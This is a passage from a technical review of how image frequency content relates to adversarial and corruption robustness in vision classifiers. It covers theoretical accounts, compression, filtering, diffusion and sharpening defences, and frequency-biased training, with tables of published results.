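Real networks use filters only a few pixels wide, a case that Gunasekar and colleagues left open. Ortega Caro and colleagues argue that short filters push the learned weights, and with them adversarial perturbations, towards high frequencies. They base this on the Fourier uncertainty principle, which means that a pattern confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a few frequencies. For example, in a 32-pixel row, the smoothing filter (1, 2, 1) still passes a wave of 8 cycles at half the strength of a constant signal. A filter as wide as the row could remove everything above 4 cycles.

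The uncertainty principle implies a spread across frequencies, though, not a preference for high ones. Spreading adds high frequencies only if a wider filter would have concentrated on low ones. This is likely for photographs, but it means the effect depends on the data as well as the architecture. The paper's theorem also covers only linear networks.

The experiments are more persuasive. In *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (2024), the published version of the work, Caro, Ju and colleagues planted a class-specific signal in one frequency band of CIFAR-10 at a time. They made the high-frequency signal a thousand times weaker than the low-frequency one, to match the natural strength of each band. The accuracies below are for linear networks with three hidden layers; the fully connected row comes from the 2020 version.

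| Network | No signal | Low-frequency signal | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 41% | 100% | 46% | 41% |
| Convolutional, image-wide filters | 40% | 100% | 40% | 41% |
| Convolutional, short filters | 43% | 100% | 94% | 98% |
| Short filters, different at each position | 42% | 100% | 47% | 55% |

A network with short filters can fully exploit the finer signals only if it applies the same filter at every position, as convolution does. A predictive feature makes a network fragile only if the network learns to use it, and two of the networks ignored the high-frequency signal even though it was almost perfectly predictive (third row of the table).

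Caro and colleagues compared pretrained models on ImageNet by the frequency below which half of an adversarial perturbation's energy lies. This frequency was highest for purely convolutional networks and lower for vision transformers, especially those with large patches. In the 2020 version of the paper, however, the attack succeeded on at least 99.7% of CIFAR-10 test images for every architecture, including transformers.

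Untrained networks can also be fragile. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, used the Fourier structure of convolution to prove that most convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial perturbations of ℓ2 size around ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the norm of the image and d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, this is about 1.8% of the image's norm, up to a constant factor. A random network has learned no predictive features, so such features cannot be the only source of adversarial examples.

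### The spectrum of the training images

*Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues, 2022) attributes frequency sensitivity to the images. It studies weight decay, a common addition to the loss that penalises large weights. The "representation cost" of a function is the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network can compute it. The paper shows that this cost becomes a separate penalty on each frequency in a linear convolutional network. The penalty again favours few frequencies as depth grows.

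The simplest case has one layer and a squared-error loss. If different frequencies are nearly uncorrelated across images, the weight at frequency k is

v(k) ≈ τ(k) / (τ(k) + λ) · v₀(k)

where τ(k) is the variance of the images' coefficient at that frequency, λ is the strength of the weight decay and v₀(k) is the weight without it. Suppose τ falls as 1/f² and λ is 1% of the variance at one cycle. The weight at one cycle then keeps 99% of its size, and the weight at 16 cycles keeps 28%.

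Godfrey and colleagues conclude that networks trained on photographs should be most sensitive to low frequencies. This also requires that v₀ not rise too steeply with frequency, but it may if faint detail is predictive. In the two-coefficient images of the first section, v₀ is 5 for the faint high-frequency coefficient and 0 for the strong low-frequency one. The two coefficients are correlated, so the weights must be calculated from the full equations. With λ = 0.01, the weights are 3.0 on the high-frequency coefficient and 0.08 on the low-frequency one, and the classifier is still always right but fragile. With λ = 1, they are 0.08 and 0.19, so the classifier follows the robust low-frequency coefficient and its accuracy drops to 90%.

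The theory predicts that a network's sensitivity to each frequency follows the spectrum of its training images, and that the match is closer with greater depth and with stronger weight decay. Godfrey and colleagues trained nonlinear networks on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, and measured gradients at each frequency. These predictions all held in networks with image-wide filters. In VGG networks, which have small filters, sensitivity generally fell with frequency after training on natural images. After training on images without the lowest frequencies, sensitivity was smallest near the cutoff and rose on both sides. The effect of depth was less clear in VGG networks.

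The rise below the cutoff is a problem for the theory, because frequencies absent from the training images should end up with no weight. Random weights left over from initialization do not seem to cause it, because untrained networks were often less sensitive to those frequencies than trained ones. Godfrey and colleagues suspect that small filters, pooling and nonlinear steps cause the rise. The theory's predictions could also fail in networks with residual (skip) connections and under a contrastive loss, which trains a network to match related images without class labels.

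### Margins and predictive features

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) argue that networks place decision boundaries only along directions that help to separate the training classes. They measured each test image's ℓ2 margin within one small set of cosine frequencies at a time. On their argument, a small margin indicates that the network uses those frequencies to tell the classes apart.

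Results on artificial data with 100 dimensions, only one of which predicted the label, fit this well. The median margin was 2.5 along the predictive direction and 12.4 for perturbations limited to the other 99 but free to combine them. On ImageNet and on the handwritten digits of MNIST, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On CIFAR-10, they were fairly even across the spectrum. By this measure, an ImageNet network is most fragile along low-frequency directions because it relies on them.

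To test whether the data cause the pattern, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies of every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet the margins largely swapped too, though not exactly, so architecture does not determine which frequencies a network is sensitive to. They also trained on CIFAR-10 images that kept only the lowest 16-by-16 block of cosine coefficients, which are waves of up to 7.5 cycles along each axis. Accuracy on normal images fell by only about three points, and margins at high frequencies became very large. In the highest band, 95% of images needed a change with an ℓ2 norm above about 5 to alter the network's prediction, which is ten times a common limit for CIFAR-10.

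These interventions cannot separate this explanation from that of Godfrey and colleagues, because exchanging or deleting frequencies moves or removes both their variance and their information about the label. A cleaner test would rescale every frequency to equal variance without changing its relation to the label. The signals planted by Caro and colleagues approximate a component that is very weak but highly predictive, and the behavior of short-filter networks in that experiment matched the component's predictiveness rather than its variance.

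The claim that networks create boundaries only along predictive directions is also too strong. For example, after Nakkiran's network memorised mislabelled images, it became sensitive to non-predictive pixel noise.

### What Wang's corollary requires

Wang, Wu and colleagues argue formally that accuracy and robustness conflict. They assume that people see only the low-frequency part x_low of an image x, so x and x_low have the same correct label. They also assume that the model classifies x and x_low differently for at least one image. They derive the corollary that the model cannot classify this image both accurately and robustly if the perturbation budget ε exceeds the distance between x and x_low. If the model classifies x correctly, it must misclassify x_low, which is within the budget.

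The distance is large compared with usual budgets. In the earlier example of a 32-by-32 channel with a 1/f² spectrum and a pixel standard deviation of 0.2, about 12% of the variance lies beyond a radius of 12, the cutoff in Wang, Wu and colleagues' best-known examples. Removing that part changes the pixels by a root-mean-square of about 18 brightness steps out of 255, so the largest change is at least that big. With three similar colour channels, the ℓ2 distance is about 3.9. The usual CIFAR-10 budgets are 8 steps for the largest change, which Wang, Wu and colleagues also use for adversarial training, and 0.5 for the ℓ2 distance.

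Smoother images are closer to their low-pass versions. At the same contrast, an image could be within 8 steps of its low-pass version only if at most 2.5% of its variance lay beyond the cutoff, and within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 only if at most 0.2% did. Some images probably meet these limits, but the model's prediction must also change when one of them is low-pass filtered.

For typical images, the corollary shows that a model whose prediction changes when an image is filtered is not robust to changes as large as the filtering. It does not show that robustness within ordinary perturbation budgets reduces accuracy. It also does not show that the conflict is unavoidable, because the second assumption describes a particular trained model, and another model might give the same answer for both versions of the image. The argument does not depend on frequency, since any altered copy that people would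 label the same way could replace x_low.

### Spectral bias concerns a different frequency

Discussions of this subject often cite "spectral bias", the tendency of networks to learn low frequencies first. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) use "frequency" to mean how quickly the learned function's output rises and falls as its input changes. Their experiment used no images. They trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves from 200 points on a line, and it learned the low-frequency waves first, even when the high-frequency ones were stronger.

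A model can compute a low-frequency function of its input that depends only on high spatial frequencies in the image, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a score proportional to the amplitude of the finest checkerboard pattern in an image depends only on the highest spatial frequency, but it is a linear function, so spectral bias makes it easy to learn. A score that switches sign with every small increase in average brightness depends only on the component with spatial frequency zero, but it is a high-frequency function, so spectral bias makes it hard to learn.

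The word "robust" adds to the confusion. When Rahaman and colleagues report that low frequencies are more robust, they mean robust to random changes in the network's weights, not in its input. Godfrey and colleagues blur the distinction when they summarise the finding as networks learning low-frequency modes "of input data" first.

Later theory defines the bias in terms of learning speed rather than waves. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) splits the learning process into components that proceed at different speeds. It does this with the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one input changes the outputs for others. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the smoother components are easier to learn. *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (2022) extends this kind of result to unseen inputs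 and to convolutional and residual layers.

Spectral bias is still connected to the spatial frequencies in images. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) trained CIFAR-10 networks on labels with an added wave-like disturbance that depended on one chosen spatial pattern in the image. This let them vary the frequency of the function being learned separately from the spatial frequency of the pattern. The networks learned the disturbance most readily when it depended on the low spatial frequencies common in photographs.

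Differences in variance could explain why networks learn coarse structure in photographs first, as Wang, Wu and colleagues observed, even if networks have no preference for smooth functions. Godfrey and colleagues note that in linear regression trained by gradient descent, the weight along a direction with variance τ reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−τt) of its final value after training time t. Under the 1/f² law, learning at 16 cycles is then 256 times slower than at one cycle.

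### How the predictions compare with measurements

The image-spectrum theory correctly predicts that ImageNet and SVHN networks are more sensitive to low or middle frequencies than to the highest ones. Its predictions are less accurate on CIFAR-10, where other studies found the strongest gradients at high frequencies. The disagreement is partly due to how sensitivity is measured. Godfrey and colleagues average over all coefficients of equal frequency, while *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* adds them up, which favours high frequencies. But Maiya and colleagues, who examined cosine frequencies without such sums, also found high-frequency sensitivity on CIFAR-10. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured similar margins across frequencies on that dataset, which falls between the two results.

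Attack spectra support the prediction that short, shared filters increase high-frequency sensitivity, but the gradient comparison between a vision transformer and convolutional networks on ImageNet does not clearly support it. The two kinds of evidence come from different models and measures, so neither settles how architectures rank in high-frequency sensitivity.

Adversarial training is a harder test, because it can change a network's frequency profile while the architecture and the original images stay the same. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that it increased margins most at high frequencies on all three datasets. Surprisingly, the perturbations used to train their CIFAR-10 network had almost no high-frequency content. They suggest that small changes to the training images can make a network stop using features in directions quite different from those of the changes, and produced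 such abrupt switches with artificial data.

The shrinkage formula may explain this more simply. For a linear classifier with weights w, the worst perturbation of ℓ2 norm at most ε lowers the score by ε‖w‖₂, so adversarial training penalises large weights much as weight decay does. This penalty shrinks weights most at the frequencies where images vary least, which in photographs are the high frequencies. The worst perturbation is proportional to the shrunken weights, so it is mostly low-frequency. A linear classifier would therefore show the same combination of low-frequency training perturbations and large gains in high-frequency margins, although deep networks may do so for a different reason.

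## Removing high frequencies from the input as a defence

If fragile high-frequency detail makes classifiers vulnerable, an obvious remedy is to remove it from every image before classification. This requires no change to the classifier, and JPEG compression, which is widely available, already discards much fine detail.

### Why compression looked promising

JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and takes the cosine transform of each. It then divides every coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are usually larger at high frequencies, so faint, fine detail tends to round to zero.

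In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) tested JPG compression as a defence on ImageNet with OverFeat, an early convolutional network. They perturbed each image with a one-step attack, compressed it at quality 75 and classified it again. Accuracy on unperturbed images was 58%.

| ℓ∞ budget, in brightness steps out of 255 | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after compression |
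|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% |

JPEG compression recovered about 70% of the lost accuracy at the smallest perturbation budget but only 16% at the largest. Random changes did not have the same effect. When Dziugaite and colleagues shuffled the pixel changes that compression had made and added them to the attacked images, accuracy at the smallest budget fell to 7%. They suggested that a perturbation moves a photograph away from the set of images JPEG can produce, and that compression moves it back. But they called compression far from a solution. The attack was also easy to defend against, because it targeted the network without accounting for the compression.

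*Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) reports that compression also countered DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters a model's answer. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success fell most steeply at quality 100, where compression removes almost nothing. DeepFool moves an image only just across the decision boundary, so a very slight change can move it back. This result is therefore little evidence about the role of high frequencies. However, *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) studied attacks with a fixed perturbation budget and attributed most of the benefit to suppressing high frequencies.

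The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that strong compression lowers accuracy on clean images, while weak compression often leaves the perturbation in place.

### Attacks that allow for the compression

A low-pass filter does not remove perturbations within the band it keeps. How much it helps depends on what it removes besides the perturbation. The linear classifier from the section on attack spectra has weights with an ℓ2 norm of 3 on low frequencies and 4 on high ones. If an image's low frequencies contribute s to its score and its high frequencies contribute t, the worst perturbation of ℓ2 size ε lowers the score to s + t − 5ε without the filter and s − 3ε with it. Filtering therefore helps only if t is below 2ε, which means the high frequencies contribute less to the right answer than they add to the attack's effect. Even then, the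 attack succeeds whenever s is below 3ε.

Yin and colleagues argued that no method of removing high frequencies, including JPEG compression, should withstand a worst-case attack, and later evidence supports them. Sharma and colleagues' low-frequency perturbations defeated the leading defences of 2017, and networks trained only on low-pass images scored close to zero under attack.

Unlike a fixed filter, JPEG rounds coefficients, which can magnify a perturbation. With a step size of 20, a coefficient of 29 rounds to 20 but a coefficient of 31 rounds to 40, so a change of 2 becomes a change of 20.

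Rounding also made early defences look stronger than they were. Most attacks follow the gradient, and rounding has no useful gradient. *Shield* (2018) relied partly on this. It compressed each block at a randomly chosen quality and passed the image to several networks trained on compressed pictures. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) showed that blocking the gradient is weak protection. Of nine defences presented at a leading machine-learning conference that year, seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. An evaluator can attack such defences by replacing steps like rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and by averaging over random choices. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) applied both techniques to Shield, averaging over its four quality levels.

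Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, ran attacks of this kind on several compression methods placed in front of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The methods included JPEG and neural networks trained to compress images. Some of these networks can produce "realistic" output, meaning they fill in plausible texture where compression has destroyed the original, such as new leaves on a tree. The table gives accuracy under the most effective attack they found.

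| Compression method | Budget 4, less realistic | Budget 4, more realistic | Budget 8, less realistic | Budget 8, more realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 5.2% | – | 0.2% | – |
| Hyperprior and its realistic version, HiFiC | 1.0% | 11.8% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| CRDR | 16.3% | 34.5% | 8.6% | 21.2% |
| MRIC | 26.7% | 39.0% | 12.2% | 21.1% |

JPEG compression gives almost no protection against an attacker who knows it is being used. Accuracy was below 1% at both budgets when a vision transformer replaced the ResNet.

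The realistic methods are more robust, which counts against the idea that high frequencies are best removed. CRDR and MRIC each have an adjustable realism setting, so each comparison is within one system, and the setting that restores fine detail is the more robust one. The gain seems to come from replacing the attacker's detail with detail typical of natural images. However, the accuracies may overstate robustness, since most of the attacks ran for only ten steps.

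### Networks trained with a filter in front

A network trained without high frequencies can at least adapt to their absence. Yin and colleagues trained networks with a low-pass filter on the input and tested them on common corruptions. The filter's cutoff was 7 cycles along each axis on CIFAR-10 and 22 on ImageNet.

| Test images | CIFAR-10: no filter | Low-pass | High-pass | ImageNet: no filter | Low-pass | High-pass |
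|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 92% | 94% | 76% | 71% | 75% |
| Average over corruptions | 77% | 83% | 68% | 51% | 52% | 48% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 74% | 54% | 43% | 49% | 38% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 57% | 88% | 47% | 42% | 60% | 35% |
| Pixelation | 73% | 92% | 62% | 58% | 68% | 52% |
| Contrast | 82% | 69% | 78% | 44% | 35% | 49% |
| Fog | 90% | 82% | 88% | 57% | 40% | 65% |

On CIFAR-10, the low-pass filter raises average accuracy by about six points, but AutoAugment does better without removing any frequencies. On ImageNet, the average hardly changes because large losses in fog and at low contrast cancel most of the gains.

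Most of the benefit comes on blur and pixelation, which damage detail that the filter would have removed anyway. The gains on noise are surprisingly small. The ImageNet filter removes about 96% of the energy of independent pixel noise, yet accuracy on Gaussian noise rises only from 45% to 49%. The filter cannot improve the signal-to-noise ratio at any frequency it keeps. With the filter in place, noise still lowers accuracy by 22 points compared with clean images, so the remaining low frequencies are far from robust.

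The high-pass filter is much milder than its name suggests, removing less than 1% of the coefficients on ImageNet. By Yin and colleagues' definition, it removes only waves that complete no cycles along at least one axis, which amounts to subtracting the average of every row and column. Fog brightens large areas of a picture, so subtracting these averages probably cancels part of it. That alone may explain the rise from 57% to 65%, even if the network has not learned to recognise foggy objects by their fine detail.

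### Smoothing a network's filters

Wang, Wu and colleagues made the network's first layer less responsive to fine detail without changing the images. They had noticed that adversarially trained networks have smoother first-layer filters, with smaller differences between neighbouring weights. They therefore smoothed a trained network's filters directly, adding to each weight ρ times the sum of its eight neighbours and repeating the border values at the edges.

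In one dimension, where each weight has two neighbours, smoothing with ρ = 0.5 turns the filter (−1, 2, −1) into (−0.5, 1, −0.5). With ρ = 1, all three weights become zero, so later layers lose the signal they were trained to use, and the network is not retrained to compensate.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ budgets are for pixel values from 0 to 1, so 0.03 is about 8 brightness steps out of 255.

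| Network | Clean | One-step attack, ε = 0.03 | Stronger attack, ε = 0.03 | Stronger attack, ε = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Standard, smoothed with ρ = 0.25 | 74.3% | 16.0% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Standard, smoothed with ρ = 1 | 63.1% | 17.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 70.7% | 43.5% | 40.3% | 3.8% |
| Adversarially trained, smoothed with ρ = 1 | 63.8% | 35.6% | 33.7% | 13.1% |

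At the largest budget, the smoothed standard network is more accurate than the adversarially trained one, as Wang, Wu and colleagues point out, but both score below the 10% that a classifier would get under any attack by giving every image the same label. At ε = 0.03, smoothing raises the standard network's accuracy from 0.3% to 8.6%, which is still below 10%, and it lowers clean accuracy by more than 22 points. Smoothing the adversarially trained network makes it less robust at the budget it was trained for. Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that robust networks tend to have smooth filters, but that smooth filters do not always make a network robust.

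### What object detection loses

Classification needs only one label per picture, so tests of it may understate how useful fine detail is. Wang, Wu and colleagues also tested RetinaNet, a network that locates and names the objects in an image, on 5,000 photographs from the COCO dataset. Its mean average precision, a score that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections, fell from 35.6% on the original images to 27.5% on low-pass versions with a radius of 128, and to 10.7% on the high-pass versions.

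They suggest that small objects suffer most, which is plausible because a cutoff of 128 cycles in an image 640 pixels wide removes any detail finer than 5 pixels per cycle. An object 320 pixels wide can still contain 64 cycles of detail, but one 16 pixels wide can contain only about three. They give examples but no scores by object size. They could also see no reason why RetinaNet recognised some objects better after filtering in 1,684 images. The network had not been trained on filtered images, so part of the drop in performance probably comes from unfamiliarity, as in Jo and Bengio's experiments.

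### Comparing an image with its low-pass copy

Recent defences often use a filter to detect an attack instead of classifying the filtered image. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed such a defence for CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. They filtered 1,000 ImageNet images more and more strongly and measured how far CLIP's internal features moved. The features of clean and randomly noisy images changed gradually, while those of attacked images changed abruptly once the filter removed the middle and high frequencies.

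Their defence compares an image's features with those of its low-pass copy. If the cosine similarity is at least 0.85, the image goes to CLIP unchanged. Otherwise, the defence searches for a small correction to the image that moves its features towards those of the low-pass copy and away from their original values. The table compares this defence with plain low-pass filtering under a 50-iteration attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4 steps. Results are averaged over several datasets in each group.

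| Defence | Everyday objects: clean | Attacked | Fine-grained classes: clean | Attacked | Scenes: clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 0.0% | 76.2% | 0.0% | 40.3% | 0.0% |
| Low-pass filter | 78.6% | 37.4% | 68.2% | 11.3% | 37.0% | 8.0% |
| Comparison and correction | 78.7% | 78.0% | 74.8% | 75.4% | 39.8% | 43.8% |

The attacker in these tests did not know about the defence. Every attack targeted CLIP itself or, in some experiments with other models, a substitute for the target. The last row shows that the measured accuracy under attack is not worst-case accuracy. An attacker can always leave an image unmodified, so accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation can never exceed clean accuracy, but the measured accuracy does for both fine-grained classes and scenes. Nie and colleagues suggest that the correction exploits information about the decision boundary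 contained in the perturbations. An attacker who knew about the correction would have no reason to supply that information.

They also argue mathematically that low-frequency attacks are inherently inefficient. In their argument, a perturbation δ conflicts with keeping the features consistent under low-pass filtering by an amount ‖JPδ‖², where P is a high-pass filter and J describes how the features respond to small changes. But this conflict is zero for a purely low-frequency perturbation, because Pδ is zero. The argument assumes that effective perturbations are high-frequency, so it cannot show that low-frequency attacks are inefficient.

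Their experiments are better evidence. Low-frequency attacks on CLIP needed a budget of 16 steps to do as much damage as high-frequency attacks with 2. They also report that about 90% of the gradient's energy is at middle and high frequencies, but this is weaker evidence. If the boundary between low and middle frequencies is at 40 cycles, the radius of their filter, about 90% of the coefficients in a 224-pixel image lie beyond it, so a flat spectrum would give the same figure.

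The defence fails when the attack is mostly low-frequency. Against an attack that shifts the colours of the whole picture, ImageNet accuracy was 3.7% with the defence and 2.2% for undefended CLIP. The colour shift passes through the filter, so it also corrupts the copy that the defence uses as its reference. Such an attack is not, however, confined to a small ℓ∞ budget.

*FPT-Noise* (2025) protects CLIP by adding noise with frequency content adapted to each image. At a budget of 1 step, it raises accuracy under attack by an average of 52 points and lowers clean accuracy by about one point. In these tests, the attackers have full access to the model but do not know that a defence is in use.

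### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model can remove an adversarial perturbation by adding random noise to the image and then removing the noise step by step, which generates a similar image without the perturbation. In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied how this process affects an image's amplitude and phase at each frequency. They found that attacks damage both more at higher frequencies, while the added noise disturbs every frequency, including the low ones that the attack barely changed.

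The 1/f spectrum helps explain why damage to phase rises with frequency. In the earlier example of a 32-by-32 channel, a perturbation of 0.1, a quarter-cycle out of step with the wave it perturbs, shifts the phase of the wave at one cycle by about 3 degrees. It shifts the much fainter wave at 15 cycles by about 38 degrees. A perturbation with equal energy at all frequencies would therefore damage phase mostly in fine detail.

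Pei and colleagues use the low frequencies of the attacked image to guide a diffusion model. At each step of noise removal, they copy the attacked image's low-frequency amplitudes into the generated image and keep the generated image's low-frequency phases within a set range of the attacked image's. The diffusion model supplies the rest, so this method, like realistic compression, replaces fine detail instead of only removing it. *MANI-Pure* (2025) keeps the same procedure but also adapts the added noise to the strength of each frequency.

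Pei and colleagues report that they used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence, and that their method did better than most existing defences. But some adaptive attacks are tailored to a defence more closely than others, and Räber and colleagues warn that diffusion purification has a history of incomplete tests. Researchers who broke an early version then tested their own improved version only with the attack that had broken the early one. For Pei and colleagues' method, the most informative test would concentrate the perturbation in the low-frequency amplitudes, because the method copies these into its output unchanged.

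### Sharpening images in advance

If high-frequency detail were simply a liability, strengthening it should make images easier to attack. Liang and Pun (2026), in *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, found the opposite. They sharpened images before any attack took place, using

x + α · (K ∗ x)

where K ∗ x is the image's response to a Laplacian filter, which subtracts the neighbouring pixels from each pixel. With the usual weights of 8 at the centre and −1 for each neighbour, α = 0.25 multiplies the finest horizontal or vertical stripes by four. On a 224-pixel image, it strengthens a horizontal or vertical wave of 16 cycles by only about 15%.

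Liang and Pun got the idea from averaging the perturbations that ten classifiers produced for the same image. The average pointed partly against the image's Laplacian response, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2 (the paper sometimes omits the minus sign). The attacks therefore tend to weaken an image's own fine detail as well as adding new patterns. Liang and Pun call this a critical component of the classifiers' shared vulnerability, but with a cosine of that size, it accounts for only about 4% of the averaged perturbation's energy.

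The tests used transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes a perturbation on one model and applies it to others. Sharpening reduced the success of these attacks by 12.7% on average. The success rate of attacks aimed at a particular wrong class fell from 10.7% to 4.1%. Clean accuracy changed by 0.2% with α = 0.10 and 1.5% with α = 0.25. The benefit persisted with JPEG compression between the sharpening and the attack.

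The attacker worked from the sharpened images but had no access to the target model and did not try to undo the sharpening. The results therefore show that sharpening hinders transfer, but not how well it would work against an attacker with full access.

Sharpening an image before an attack and filtering it afterwards can both help because they act at different times. As with the rescaled high-pass images, magnifying a faint coefficient before a disturbance makes the coefficient harder to reverse, while magnifying it after the attack would magnify the perturbation too and gain nothing. This fits the view that fine detail is predictive and that much of its fragility comes from its faintness. A defender who handles an image before the attacker does therefore has a reason to strengthen the detail rather than discard it.

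## Changing which frequencies a model relies on during training

Adversarially trained networks often respond less to high frequencies than standard-trained ones, but this could be a side effect of whatever makes them robust. To test whether frequency reliance itself affects robustness, several groups have changed it directly during training and then measured robustness.

### Copying the frequency profile of brain-guided networks

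Shao and colleagues started from the brain-guided networks described earlier, each trained to classify photographs while matching the outputs of its next-to-last layer to activity in one human visual area. Networks matched to areas later in the visual pathway were more robust. Matching random signals, or brain responses to the wrong pictures, did not improve robustness by a comparable amount.

The more robust of these networks had larger shares of adversarial energy in the "human channel" (28 to 56 cycles per image) and below 3.5 cycles per image, and a smaller share in the top octave. The correlations were strong, but they rest on only ten networks, each compared with the same baseline. They are also not independent of one another, because the shares add up to 100% and a network with a smaller share in the top octave must have a larger share elsewhere.

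To test for a causal effect, Shao and colleagues trained new networks to favour particular bands. They used phase scrambling, which randomises the positions of the waves outside a chosen band. This destroys the outlines and textures in the scrambled frequencies but leaves their energy unchanged. The new phase of each coefficient is the angle of

M · e^(iφ) + (1 − M) · e^(iφᵣ)

where φ is the original phase, φᵣ a random one, and M a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the original survives. At M = ½ the new phase lies halfway between the two, so it is never more than 90 degrees off.

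A filter only removes the unwanted frequencies, whereas scrambling keeps them at full strength but without useful content, so the network has to learn to ignore them. Shao and colleagues also tried filters, which shifted frequency reliance less precisely and did not improve robustness.

They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on 50 ImageNet classes, with 30% or 50% of the training images scrambled. One condition preserved the human channel, and another preserved only frequencies below 3.5 cycles. Two more preserved wider low-frequency ranges from earlier studies in which training on blurred images had made networks more robust. One of those studies used a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels. On a 224-pixel image, that blur still passes half the amplitude at 28 cycles and a sixteenth at 56, so the earlier robustness gains could have come partly from the human channel.

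Networks trained to favour the human channel were less robust than the baseline, and scrambling more images reduced their robustness further. Favouring both the human channel and the lowest frequencies also reduced robustness. The low-frequency conditions matched the baseline or slightly improved on it. Measurements confirmed that the networks had shifted their reliance to the intended bands, so a weak intervention does not explain the failure to improve robustness.

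Larger shifts towards low frequencies did not make these networks more robust. In a comparison that matched the brain-guided networks' training more closely, the network that favoured frequencies below 3.5 cycles shifted about twice as far towards low frequencies as the brain-guided ones did, yet it was no more robust than any of them. Another low-frequency network shifted up to four times as far, but it was only as robust as the network guided by the lateral occipital area, whose reliance on low frequencies had barely changed.

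Low frequencies still seem to contribute to robustness. When Shao and colleagues scrambled only the human channel, robustness fell, but it fell further when they scrambled only the frequencies below 3.5 cycles. They conclude that a changed frequency profile is mostly a by-product of learning more brain-like representations. As evidence, they report that most of the frequency-biased networks had representations no more brain-like than the baseline's.

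The study is small, testing only one architecture and only gradient-based attacks. Its robustness score averages accuracy under attack over ℓ∞ budgets from 1 to 7 brightness steps out of 255, so a less accurate network would score lower even if its correct answers were no easier to change. This could account for part of the harm in the human-channel condition, where up to half the training images lacked intelligible coarse structure.

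### Penalising sensitivity to chosen frequencies

Another approach leaves the training images alone and adds a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, take the Fourier transform of the gradient and score its balance. For one row or column of the spectrum, with magnitudes M₁ to Mₗ from lowest to highest frequency, the score is

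B = M₁^α₁ · M₂^α₂ · … · Mₗ^αₗ

where the exponents fall evenly from 1 to −1. Magnitudes of 4, 2 and 1 give 4¹ · 2⁰ · 1⁻¹ = 4. Training then rewards a high score, or a low one to push the network towards high frequencies.

On CIFAR-10, the low-frequency version kept clean accuracy at 93.1% and raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 48.7% to 54.3%, but accuracy at low contrast fell from 75.1% to 73.5%. Yin and colleagues described this trade-off. On CIFAR-100, the pattern was nearly the reverse. Accuracy rose by about three points in fog and at low contrast and by one point under Gaussian noise, but fell by two points under impulse noise. The two CIFAR-100 networks also had different learning rates, which may have affected the comparison.

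The penalty had no effect on adversarial robustness. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was zero with or without it under a 50-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Chan and colleagues infer that strong adversarial perturbations are more than high-frequency noise.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect this result, which is that doubling every magnitude leaves B unchanged, so the penalty controls the balance of the gradient but not its size. The linear classifier from the section on attack spectra had weights with an ℓ2 norm of 3 on low frequencies and 4 on high ones. Exchanging the two norms would make it rely mainly on low frequencies, but the worst perturbation of size ε would still lower its score by 5ε.

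Chan and colleagues then combined the penalty with one-step adversarial training, the cheapest kind. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies:

| Test images | Standard training | One-step, pushed towards high frequencies | One-step, no penalty | One-step, pushed towards low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.1% | 83.2% | 84.8% | 79.9% |
| Fog | 86.2% | 67.2% | 63.0% | 56.6% |
| Contrast | 75.1% | 50.9% | 44.1% | 42.0% |
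| Impulse noise | 56.5% | 57.7% | 64.5% | 71.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 48.7% | 62.9% | 69.4% | 76.6% |

Across the three adversarially trained networks, accuracy on every corruption in the table changes in the direction the frequency account predicts. This is some of the best evidence that frequency bias itself affects corruption robustness, although results varied by several points between training runs. But even the network pushed towards high frequencies is 19 points less accurate on fog than the standard-trained network, so frequency bias explains only part of the lost accuracy.

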